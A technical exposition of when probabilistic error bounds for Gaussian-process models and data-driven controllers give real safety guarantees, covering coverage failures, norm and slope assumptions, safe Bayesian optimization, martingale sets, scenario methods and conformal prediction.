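Statisticians have long studied when 95% credibility also gives 95% coverage for functions. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, study a model that in effect repeats the one-number example infinitely many times. The unknown function is a list of coefficients θ₁, θ₂, …, each measured with independent normal noise. The prior for θᵢ is normal with variance i^(−1−2α), so a larger α means a smoother prior.

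If the prior is smoother than the truth, the higher coefficients resemble the unusual carts. With α = 2, the tenth coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 0.003. If the true coefficients shrink more slowly, as i^(−1.5), the tenth is 0.03, or ten standard deviations from the prior mean, and the hundredth is a hundred standard deviations away. Szabó and colleagues summarise earlier work on fixed α as showing that credible sets usually have good coverage if the prior is rougher than the truth, but can have zero coverage if it is smoother. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) also reports that coverage can tend to zero even in this simple model, and that a slightly rougher prior can fix this.

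Nobody knows the true smoothness, so α is usually fitted to the data by maximum likelihood. Szabó and colleagues prove that the resulting credible set can miss the true function. They construct a function whose coefficients have long runs of zeros. When there is just enough data to estimate the coefficients up to the end of such a run, the function looks smoother than it is, so the fitted α is too large and the credible set too small. Coverage tends to zero along the sequence of these sample sizes.

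Their positive result covers functions with a "polished tail", meaning that the total energy at frequencies beyond any point is at most a fixed multiple of the energy in the block of frequencies just after that point. For these functions, the coverage tends to one if the designer enlarges the credible set by a large enough constant factor. Almost every draw from any of their priors has a polished tail, so someone who believes the prior has no reason to object to the condition. Even so, their result requires setting the first coefficient to zero. Its prior is N(0,1) whatever α is, and a true value far from zero would make the coverage arbitrarily small, as with the carts.

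The squared-exponential kernel does worse. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, analyse a close approximation to it with a fitted length scale. As n, a measure of the amount of data, grows, the coverage tends to zero for every function in a broad class with limited smoothness. Enlarging the set by a factor that grows more slowly than √ln n doesn't prevent this. For extremely smooth functions, whose coefficients fall off exponentially, a constant factor is enough.

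They also simulated ordinary regression with the squared-exponential kernel, fitting the length scale and the noise level to the data. They repeated each experiment 100 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true function at three inputs, one of them the function's peak:

| Measurements | Coverage at 0.25 | Coverage at the peak (0.3188) | Coverage at 0.75 | Average interval width |
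|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0.40 |
| 500 | 69% | 1% | 92% | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |

More data made the coverage worse at 0.25 because the interval shrank faster than the error in its centre. An engineer who checked this model only at 0.75 would have found nothing wrong.

Hadji and Szabó tried two ways to improve coverage. Multiplying the interval width by ln n raised coverage at the peak to at least 96%, but made the intervals 4.6 to 6.9 times as wide. Shortening the fitted length scale roughly doubled the width and gave at least 96% coverage at the other two inputs, but only 35% to 55% at the peak. Their theorem for the second method allows a further constant factor that the simulated intervals lacked, and it concerns the total error over all inputs, whereas a controller that plans near a peak needs the bound to hold at the peak.

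These results are consistent with the random-function theorem, because the theorem averages over functions drawn from a prior that the engineer fixed in advance, while the results concern individual functions and, mostly, priors fitted to the data.

### The case for a fixed truth and the case for a prior

Fiedler and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on practical error bounds, argue that safety guarantees in control need frequentist coverage. Robust control designs a controller for a set of possible systems, but the real machine is one particular system, and the guarantee applies to it only if the set contains it. In their paper on controller synthesis from the same year, they say that the GP's posterior distribution can't directly supply such a set because it is Bayesian, but that a link through the RKHS can. They describe Bayesian approaches to controller design as complementary to theirs.

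Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prefer to take the probability over the prior. They object that the fixed-function bounds depend on constants that are very hard to calculate, which is harmless in a theoretical analysis but prevents engineers from using the bounds on real tasks, and that the RKHS is a small space that gets smaller as the kernel gets smoother. Their bound therefore assumes that the function is a draw from the GP, and it uses limits on the function's slope to cover the gaps between inputs. An earlier version of the work, *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019), shows how to estimate these limits from the GP itself. Conversely, the 2021 paper uses what an engineer knows about the slope to constrain the choice of prior. An engineer who knows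 that the cart's overshoot changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre can use that when fitting the kernel, but there is no comparably simple way to turn the same knowledge into a norm limit.

Fiedler and colleagues concede much of this. They say that it can be difficult to find a norm limit that is large enough but not too conservative, and they leave a systematic way of deriving one from engineering knowledge to future work. They respond to the 2019 paper by saying that it works in a probabilistic setting, whereas their own bounds are for the worst case.

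Both arguments are a little weaker than they look. Robust control doesn't itself require a fixed true function, because the step from a set of models to the real machine is valid for either kind of probability. But a credible set can't provide a guarantee for each possible machine separately. Fiedler and colleagues are right that robust control has traditionally provided that guarantee, and it would presumably matter to a customer whose cart is unusual.

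The small size of the RKHS is a limitation, but Lederer and colleagues compare it with the support of the prior, roughly the set of functions that the prior doesn't rule out. A function can be in the support and still have poor coverage. For example, the support of N(0,1) is the whole number line, including the offset of 3, where the 95% interval contains the true value 41% of the time.

If a factory has measured the offsets of hundreds of carts, the prior is a claim about those carts that the engineer can test, and an average over them is useful to whoever runs the fleet. For a single prototype there is no population to draw from, so the prior expresses a degree of belief, and the 95% is only as persuasive as that belief. A norm limit is at least a claim about the prototype itself, though the engineer may have no good way to check it.

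### Mixing the two

A guarantee is unjustified when β comes from one theorem and the interpretation of the probability comes from the other. The general error bound in the review by Scampicchio and colleagues has this problem. Its probability is over the updated GP, so it reads as a credibility statement, but the constant in the formula depends on quantities such as the largest RKHS norm, which come from theorems about fixed functions and random noise.

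For the usual kernels, the GP prior assigns probability zero to the RKHS, and so does the posterior, because no finite set of noisy measurements can raise a probability from zero. The condition that the norm is at most B therefore fails with probability one under the distribution that the formula uses. The same review mentions elsewhere that GP draws lie outside the RKHS. Stating both assumptions wouldn't help, because the probability that both hold is zero.

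The resulting statement may still be true by luck. For the cart's six runs, Abbasi-Yadkori's formula with B = 1 gave β = 4.0. For a function drawn from the GP, one dataset and a finite number of inputs N, the argument of Srinivas and colleagues shows that

$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$$

is enough. With δ = 5% this is 3.5 for a dial with 20 positions and 4.5 for one with 1,000. So a β of 4.0 does give 95% credibility on the coarse dial, though not for the reason the fixed-function theorem gives, and on the fine dial the formula no longer confirms it.

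The opposite mixture is more dangerous, because β is then usually too small. An engineer might take β = 3.5 from the random-function theorem and write that the bound holds for this particular cart in 95% of repetitions of the trial runs. That claim needs a norm limit, which the engineer hasn't stated. In the one-number example, the same mistake would be to claim 95% coverage for the cart with an offset of 15 cm.

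The quickest way to tell what the probability is over is to look for B in the formula for β. If B appears, the probability must be over the noise, and the engineer can write, "If this cart's unknown function has a norm of at most 1, our method gives a valid bound in at least 95% of repetitions of the six runs." If β comes from the normal distribution of the updated GP, the correct sentence is "If the unknown function is a draw from our prior, then given these six measurements, the bound holds with at least 95% probability."

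## When the prior or the complexity limit is wrong

Both of those sentences begin with "if", and δ does not include the probability that the condition is false. Let A be the event that all of a theorem's assumptions are true, and let q be the probability that they aren't. The theorem limits the risk of failure only when A holds, so

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \Pr[\text{failure} \mid A]\,(1-q) + \Pr[\text{failure} \mid \text{not } A]\,q \;\le\; \delta(1-q) + q \;\le\; \delta + q$$

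With δ = 0.1% and q = 10%, the total can reach 10.1%. Reducing δ to one in a million only brings it down to 10.0%.

For a single cart, q is a degree of belief, because the brakes either satisfy the norm limit or they don't. A team with a track record could treat q as a frequency. But to show with 95% confidence that its assumptions fail in at most 0.1% of projects, the team would need to have checked them afterward in about 3,000 comparable projects and found that they held in every one. I doubt any team building controllers has such a record, so a δ of 0.1% is usually far more precise than what the team knows about q.

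This affects how a designer should use a wider margin. For the cart's six runs, reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% in Abbasi-Yadkori's formula widens the error bound from 8.1 cm to 10.3 cm. With δ left at 5%, the same 10.3 cm would allow a norm limit of 2.1 instead of 1. The larger norm limit uses the extra 2.2 cm better if it lowers q by more than 4.9 percentage points.

### What evidence can support each assumption

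*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) warns that with little data, short and long kernel length scales often explain the measurements about equally well. A length scale fitted by maximum likelihood can then be too long, so σ grows too slowly away from the data. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) tested SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long and δ = 1%. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs for the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%.

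**The norm limit.** In one simple case, an engineer can calculate it. For a single input between a and b and the roughest common Matérn kernel, s² exp(−|z − z′|/ℓ), the norm is

$$\|g\|_k^2 = \frac{g(a)^2+g(b)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2s^2}\int_a^b \left(\frac{g(z)^2}{\ell} + \ell\, g'(z)^2\right)dz$$

Suppose the cart's g depends only on position along the 1 m track, never exceeds 10 cm and changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre. With s = 10 cm and ℓ = 50 cm, the end points, the size of g and its slope each contribute at most 1 to the squared norm, so the norm is at most √3 ≈ 1.7. For smoother kernels, the norm also depends on higher derivatives, and for the squared-exponential kernel it depends on derivatives of every order. An engineer may know how quickly the overshoot changes along the track, but is unlikely to know its tenth derivative. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas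 for the norm and found none that can be used to calculate a number from realistic engineering knowledge in non-trivial cases.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the slope limit, or Lipschitz constant, from physics or detailed simulations. Measurements are a poor source because the steepest slope between two measured points is only a lower bound on the steepest slope anywhere, and every measurement used for the estimate already has to be safe.

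The noise level is the easiest assumption to check, because the engineer can repeat one command and measure the scatter. If six runs have a standard deviation of 5 cm and the noise is normal, the true standard deviation is below 10.4 cm with 95% confidence. With 50 runs and the same measured standard deviation, the limit falls to 6.0 cm. The 5% chance that the limit is too low has to be added to δ. Repeated runs can't establish a maximum for the noise, so any maximum has to come from knowledge of the sensor.

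### A norm limit four times too low

Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when only the norm limit is wrong. They generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, for 20 rounds per run. The kernel was correct, δ was 1%, and they calculated β from a valid formula using different values of B. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so part of the range was unsafe. The last row of the table gives the results for their alternative algorithm, LoSBO.

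| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Violations, all functions | Violations, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Final performance measures how far the best setting found had climbed from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

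With B = 2.5, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on one function broke the safety constraint. A fixed-function theorem guarantees a violation rate of at most 1% for every permitted function, so the guarantee did not hold. The rate averaged over all functions was still below 1%, so checking only the average would have missed this failure.

The other rows show why designers don't just choose a huge B. Even when B equaled the true norm, almost a third of runs never started, and when B was twice the true norm, more than two thirds never started. Fiedler and colleagues add that users can't tell what a cautious value would be, because the norm has so little connection to what they know about the machine.

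### Safety from a slope limit alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, keeps the GP for deciding which safe input to try but not for deciding which inputs are safe. For that, it uses a slope limit L and a noise limit E. After measuring y at input x, it certifies every x′ for which

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h$$

Suppose the cart's clearance at position 4 of the brake dial measures 18 cm, the noise never exceeds 5 cm, and the clearance changes by at most 5 cm per position. The true clearance is then at least 13 cm at position 4 and at least 3 cm two positions away, so LoSBO certifies positions 2 to 6.

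The proof combines two inequalities, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| and f(x) ≥ y − E. Neither involves probability, so if both limits are correct and the starting point is safe, LoSBO never tries an unsafe input. The kernel, length scale, norm and β can be wrong without affecting safety, so the user can tune β freely to explore faster.

In the accounting above, LoSBO has a δ of zero, and all of its risk is in q. The experiments don't test that risk. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO always had a correct slope limit, and its zero violations follow from the proof. A fair comparison with the first row of the table would give LoSBO a slope limit four times too low. The case for LoSBO is that engineers are less likely to get L wrong than B. That judgement about engineers seems right for most machines, but it isn't a theorem.

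Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore enough to find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to do so in unusual cases, though they didn't encounter any.

### Putting a prior on the length scale

Other papers try to learn the missing quantity from data. Capone and colleagues do this for the length scale.

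1. They choose a prior for the length scale and update it with the measurements.
2. They find a range from ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the true length scale with probability 1 − δ.
3. They calculate σ with the shortest length scale, ℓ′, because σ then grows fastest away from the data.
4. They enlarge β to cover every model in the range.

If the bound for a known length scale has failure probability ρ, the new one holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). In one dimension, the enlarged factor is

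$$\bar\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ell''}{\ell'}}\left(\beta + \frac{2\|y\|}{\lambda}\right)$$

where β is the largest factor needed anywhere in the range and ‖y‖ is the root of the sum of squared measurements. For the cart's six runs, 20 possible commands and ρ = 5%, β is 3.5 and the second term is at least 4.9. If ℓ″ is four times ℓ′, the new factor is at least 16.8. The error bound at the tested command grows from 7 cm to at least 34 cm, and with δ = 5% the guarantee falls to 90%.

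Because the theorem's factor is so large, Capone and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments. They set its square to 2, which makes the bound about 1.4σ wide, and compared how often measured test values fell outside. On 850 measurements from a robot arm, 98% of test values fell outside the ordinary GP's bound and 8% fell outside theirs. On 450 Boston house prices, 48% fell outside the ordinary bound and 35% outside theirs. The shorter length scale therefore helped a great deal on the robot data but only a little on the house prices. These percentages aren't estimates of the theorem's failure probability, because even a correct normal model leaves 16% of values outside 1.4σ, and the test values contain noise that σ doesn't include.

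The method doesn't require a known length scale, but it assumes that the function is drawn from a GP whose kernel belongs to the chosen family and whose length scale is drawn from the chosen prior. Capone and colleagues see no comparable way to narrow down the length scale when the function is fixed.

### Estimating the norm

Data alone give only a lower limit on the true function's norm. The smoothest function through a set of exact measurements has a computable norm, and the true function's norm is at least as large. The true function could be arbitrarily more complex between the measurements.

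*PACSBO* (Tokmak et al., 2024) fills this gap with random functions. A neural network first estimates the norm. Given the measurements so far, the algorithm then generates random functions with known norms and uses their average norm to check that the estimate is large enough. This works only if the expected norm of the random functions exceeds the true norm, and the paper assumes that it does. Generating more functions gives a more accurate average, but it can't show whether the real machine's norm is below that average.

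*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces the average with a sampling method that overestimates the norm in all rounds jointly, with probability at least 1 − γ and confidence 1 − κ. In their 2026 paper, Tokmak and colleagues themselves describe such guarantees as averages over unknown functions, unlike the original guarantee, which holds for each function within a known norm limit.

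Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, avoid random functions. Let s_h be the smoothest function through exact measurements with spacing h. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s_h\|_k^2 + \|f - s_h\|_k^2$$

The first term is computable, and the second shrinks like a power of the spacing h if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Wenzel and colleagues therefore calculate the first term at progressively finer spacings and fit the curve c − c′h^b to the results. The curve equals c at h = 0, so √c is the estimated norm. A second algorithm adds up the changes between successive spacings to estimate an upper limit on the norm.

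The estimates are very accurate on test functions with known norms. For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, the true norms for three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness are 4.50, 21.2 and 64.7, and the estimates are within 0.5% of each. Wenzel and colleagues write that their second algorithm always gave an upper limit, but in their own results for the roughest kernel it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true value of 4.49880. A small safety factor would cover the difference, but the result is still an estimate and not a guaranteed limit. They acknowledge that applying the theory to finitely many points is "to some extent heuristic".

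The method also needs exact measurements at many safe inputs, up to 513 in one dimension and 6,561 in two. An engineer can't get those from a cart near a wall, but they are easy to get when the function to be learned is the output of a slow computer program. In the paper's control example, a fast approximation replaces a slow controller for a chemical reactor. The estimated norm was 46.0, and the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points of a test grid.

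### Replacing the norm with a sampling model

In their 2026 paper, Tokmak and colleagues build error bounds from functions drawn at random by computer, and these bounds need no norm limit. The drawn functions may have jumps or heavy-tailed coefficients, which a norm limit for the usual kernels would rule out. For 1,000 inputs, a 10% failure probability and 99.9% confidence over the draws, their first theorem needs 21,338 draws. With their second theorem, which counts how many draws determine the bound, sampling stopped at 674 draws in the same example.

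The guarantee from Tokmak and colleagues requires the true function and the sampled functions to share one distribution after every measurement. A correct prior is not enough to ensure this, because the true function's distribution after the measurements is then the Bayesian posterior, and they note that their sampling distribution generally differs from it. They tuned a real pendulum for 20 rounds without an unsafe experiment, but leave the effect of a wrong sampling model to future work.

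### Sets that survive a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, use the prior in their calculations without assuming that it is true. For each candidate function f, they divide its density under the prior by its density after t measurements. By Bayes' rule this ratio equals

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \text{prior}}\left[\frac{\text{likelihood of the data under } g}{\text{likelihood of the data under } f}\right]$$

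A large ratio means that functions drawn from the prior fit the data much better, on average, than f does. If f is the true function, the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, however wrong the prior is and however the controller chooses its inputs. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The set of functions whose ratio is below 20 therefore contains the true function at all times with probability at least 95%.

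The carts with a constant offset θ show how much this helps. After one measurement y, in units of 5 cm, the set is

$$|\theta - y| < \sqrt{6.7 + y^2/2}$$

The set is centred on the measurement, not pulled towards the prior mean, and it gets wider when the measurement is surprising. For a cart with an offset of 15 cm, it contains the true offset in 99.5% of repetitions, compared with 41% for the credible interval. But it is also wider. After a measurement of 15 cm, it extends 16.7 cm either way, compared with 7 cm for the credible interval.

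For functions, the user must also specify a class of possible functions, for instance through a norm limit or a slope limit. Without this restriction, the set includes functions that fit the data and take any values between the measurements. In their simulation, Neiswanger and Ramdas restrict the class indirectly, by adding 1% to the prior's variance in one step of the calculation. They drew a function with length scale 1 and gave the regression a prior with length scale 3. The ordinary GP band was wrong after three measurements and stayed wrong, while the new band was very wide at first and narrowed as data arrived.

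The noise model also has to be right. The new band still worked when the true noise was half the assumed value, but began to fail when it was double. Raising the ratio to a power below 1 widens the band and gave promising results in that test.

All these methods exchange one assumption for another:

| Method | No longer needed | Needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| LoSBO | Norm limit, correct kernel | Slope limit and maximum noise |
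| Capone and colleagues | Known length scale | A correct prior for the length scale |
| *PACSBO* | Norm limit | True norm below the expected norm of random functions |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Norm limit | Dense, exact, safe measurements and extra smoothness |
| Tokmak and colleagues (2026) | Norm limit | Truth and computer draws from one distribution |
| Neiswanger and Ramdas | Correct prior | Correct noise model and a class of possible functions |

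### Why some assumption always remains

Suppose the engineer has measured g without noise at positions 10 cm apart and found zero each time. A sticky patch could still lie between two of these positions. If g changes by at most 0.2 cm per centimetre, the patch can shift the stopping point by at most 1 cm. If g can change by up to 2 cm per centimetre, the shift can be up to 10 cm. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the width of a valid error bound in the gap depends on the assumed slope limit.

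More data narrow the gaps, but an honest confidence band cannot also adapt its width to the function's smoothness, so that it is narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones. Statisticians call a band honest if its coverage holds for every function in a class from some sample size that is the same for all of them. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, restate a theorem by Low showing that a band honest for a class of rough functions is wider than necessary for some of the smooth functions in that class, by a factor that grows without limit as data accumulate.

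Their proof of a related result shows the obstacle. It compares a flat function with many others that each have one small bump in a different place. If a band were narrow whenever the true function is flat, an engineer could detect bumps by checking whether any bumpy function fits inside it. But when the bumps are small enough and have enough possible locations, no test can reliably tell a bumpy function from the flat one. The narrow band would then also appear when there is a bump, and would miss it.

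Some estimation methods adapt to the unknown function, with error that shrinks at the best possible rate whether the function is smooth or rough. But the data can't be used to tell which rate applies, so a band can't adapt in the same way and still guarantee coverage from a fixed amount of data. Some bands do adapt and eventually cover each individual function, but the amount of data they need depends on the unknown function, so their guarantee is useless to an engineer with six runs.

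Hoffmann and Nickl show that adaptation becomes possible if one excludes the rough functions that lie too close to smooth ones. These functions have a tiny probability under a natural prior, so excluding them matters little to someone who believes that prior. But a guarantee for one particular machine still requires assuming that it isn't one of the excluded cases. Hoffmann and Nickl also show that the best possible width grows with the radius of the class, which limits a function's size and roughness much like B. Data can't reliably determine this radius without further assumptions, they show.

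Another way out is self-similarity, which requires a function to be about as rough at fine scales as its coarse-scale behaviour suggests. The band can then use what it sees at coarse scales to limit what it can't see at fine ones. A constant ε says how closely the scales must match, with smaller values allowing more functions. Armstrong (2020), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, proves that any band that adapts in this way must be wider than the ideal one by a factor proportional to

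$$\varepsilon^{-1/(2\gamma+1)}$$

where γ is the function's smoothness. For γ = 1, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 widens the band about 4.6 times. More data don't remove this factor, and no band can learn ε. If it has to be valid for a small ε, it pays the full price even when the true function would satisfy a much larger one. So the user no longer has to know the smoothness but does have to choose ε, and there may be even less engineering knowledge about ε than about B.

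### When the truth has to be on the list

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that puts the dependence on the prior directly into the formula. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a list of theories about how the world works, each with a prior probability P(i). One of them, i*, is true. An agent is about to act, and each theory gives a probability that the action causes harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

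$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\,\Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i]}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of harm under the true theory. (For an infinite list, a supremum replaces the maximum.)

The proof again uses Ville's inequality. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability is a supermartingale that starts at 1/P(i*). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δP(i*). Since the maximum includes the true theory, its harm probability then can't exceed the right-hand side.

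Suppose δ is 5% and the true theory has a prior probability of 10%. The bound then multiplies the largest product of posterior and harm probability by 200. If that product is 0.01%, the true probability of harm is at most 2%. If the true theory's prior probability is instead one in a million, the factor is 20 million and the same product gives no useful limit. To calculate a limit on the probability of harm, a user therefore needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability, without knowing which theory is true.

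If the true theory isn't on the list, P(i*) is zero and there is no bound. The same happens if the theories are functions and the prior is a GP with one of the usual kernels, because this prior gives each individual function probability zero. Neiswanger and Ramdas avoid this by comparing densities instead of probabilities, which is why they need a separate limit on the class of functions.

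## Guarantees from held-out data

Every error bound so far assumes something about the unknown function, such as a limit on its norm or slope, or a prior. An engineer who can run the finished machine many times can avoid such assumptions by counting failures, but must then assume that the test runs are like future runs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) classes such results as statistical guarantees and separates them from guarantees that rely on slope limits or known structure.

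### Counting failures

The simplest method is a test. The engineer finishes the cart's controller, stops changing it and makes N new runs. If the runs are independent and all have the same unknown violation rate, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. After k failures, the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, gives an upper limit ε on the violation rate by solving

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \delta$$

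The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. A higher rate would make so few failures less likely.

With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − ε)^N = δ. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%, an engineer who sees no failures in 299 runs can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. This sentence contains two nested probabilities:

$$\Pr_{\text{test runs}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{new run}}[\text{violation}] \le \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

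The inner probability is the violation rate in future runs of this controller, here at most 1%. The outer probability is the confidence, here 95%, and it describes the 299 test runs. A controller that fails in 2% of runs still has a 0.24% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, the engineer's statement would be false.

Lowering the violation rate generally takes many more runs than raising the confidence. Showing a violation rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure. Lowering the rate to 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995, while keeping it at 1% and raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only 1,375. If one run fails, the original requirement rises from 299 runs to 473, provided that the engineer chose the number of runs beforehand.

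### What makes runs independent

The steps in a control run are rarely independent. The cart starts each move where the last one ended, with its brakes still warm. The usual solution is to treat each whole run as one data point. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) does this with simulated robots. Each simulation gives one number, such as the total cost of the run, or 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The bound then depends only on the number of runs and the chosen confidence, so a robot hand with 20 joints needs no more runs than a cart.

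Vincent and colleagues assume that successive runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real machine's randomness exactly, including its starting states. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, so they also derive bounds that allow for a stated difference between simulation and reality. For example, if the simulator may understate the probability of a collision by up to one percentage point, 299 simulations without a collision show only that the real rate is below 2%.

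Some methods assume only exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration runs and the new run is the same in any order. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable. But if the brake pads wear down over 99 test runs, the hundredth run is likely to be the worst, so the order matters and the runs aren't exchangeable.

### Designing from the same runs

A test requires the engineer to set aside some runs and not use them for the design. In the scenario approach, the engineer instead uses recorded runs, called scenarios, to choose the best design that would have satisfied the constraint in every one of them. For the cart, this could be the smallest margin that covers the overshoot in all N runs, provided the overshoot doesn't depend on the margin.

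If the design problem is convex, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, a theorem by Campi and Garatti from 2008 gives the violation rate. With d adjustable quantities, it is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − δ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta$$

The cart's margin is a single quantity, so d = 1 and the formula is the same as for a test without failures. If the engineer sets the margin to the largest overshoot in 299 runs, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of new runs will exceed it. If the engineer instead fits a margin that grows linearly with the commanded distance, d = 2 and the same guarantee requires 473 runs.

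Neural network controllers aren't convex and can have millions of adjustable quantities. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, avoid both problems with a procedure that works for any design method:

1. Start with some default design and an empty list of runs.
2. Find the recorded run that the current design handles worst, and add it to the list.
3. Make a new design from the runs on the list.
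4. Repeat until the design satisfies the constraint in every run not on the list.

If the list ends up with k of the N runs, the limit ε solves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k}\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}}\binom{N-j}{k} = \frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k}$$

If the list is short, a few runs were enough to produce a design that works for all the others. For the cart, the procedure stops after adding the run with the largest overshoot. With 299 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.3%, compared with 1% from the convex formula. It is looser because the length of the list isn't known in advance. With 1,000 runs and a list of ten, the limit is about 2.2%.

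### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also derives a margin from recorded runs. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, which keeps calibration data separate from training data.

1. Train the model, then stop changing it.
2. Make K calibration runs and compute a score for each one. The score measures how wrong the model was, for example how far the cart stopped beyond the prediction.
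3. Sort the scores and use as the margin C the one with rank

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. The new run's score R₀ then satisfies

$$\Pr[R_0 \le C] \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration runs and α = 10%, p is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest overshoot. The proof uses only ranks. If the 99 old runs and the new one are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new overshoot is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the margin exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. If p exceeds K, the number of calibration runs, no recorded overshoot is large enough and the margin is infinite. A finite margin therefore requires at least 9 runs for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

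The probability in this guarantee, which statisticians call marginal coverage, is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. It suits a factory that calibrates each cart on 99 of that cart's own runs, because about 90% of next runs across all the carts will stay within their margins. A warehouse that copies one calibrated margin to 100 identical carts instead needs to know how often new runs will stay within that particular margin.

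### Coverage once the calibration runs are fixed

Coverage with a fixed margin varies from one set of calibration runs to another. If the runs are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. For 99 runs and a 90% target this is Beta(90, 10), with mean

$$\frac{90}{90+10} = 90\%$$

and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{90\cdot 10}{100^2\cdot 101}} = 3.0\%$$

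About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 6% give less than 85%. With 999 runs, the standard deviation of coverage falls to 0.9 percentage points. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* gives further arguments that coverage is close to its target with high probability once the calibration data are fixed.

An engineer who wants at least 90% coverage from the one set of runs actually made has to choose a higher rank. The result is training-conditional coverage, which has the same two nested probabilities as the test. The margin with rank p has a violation rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

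$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-p}\binom{K}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{K-i} \le \delta$$

For 99 runs, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the lowest suitable rank is 95, so the engineer uses the 95th smallest overshoot instead of the 90th. Lindemann and colleagues also give two simpler formulas that raise the target coverage by a fixed amount. One, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2K)), which here is 12.3 percentage points. This raises the target to 102.3% and makes the margin infinite. The other formula also gives a target above 100%, so the exact sum is worth using with a hundred runs or fewer.

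A test, a convex scenario design and a conformal margin therefore all use the same binomial sum with a different upper end:

| Method | Fixed beforehand | Determined by the data | Upper end of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Controller, number of runs, confidence | Limit on the violation rate | Number of failures |
| Scenario approach | Number of adjustable quantities | Design | That number minus 1 |
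| Conformal prediction | Rank p | Margin | K − p |

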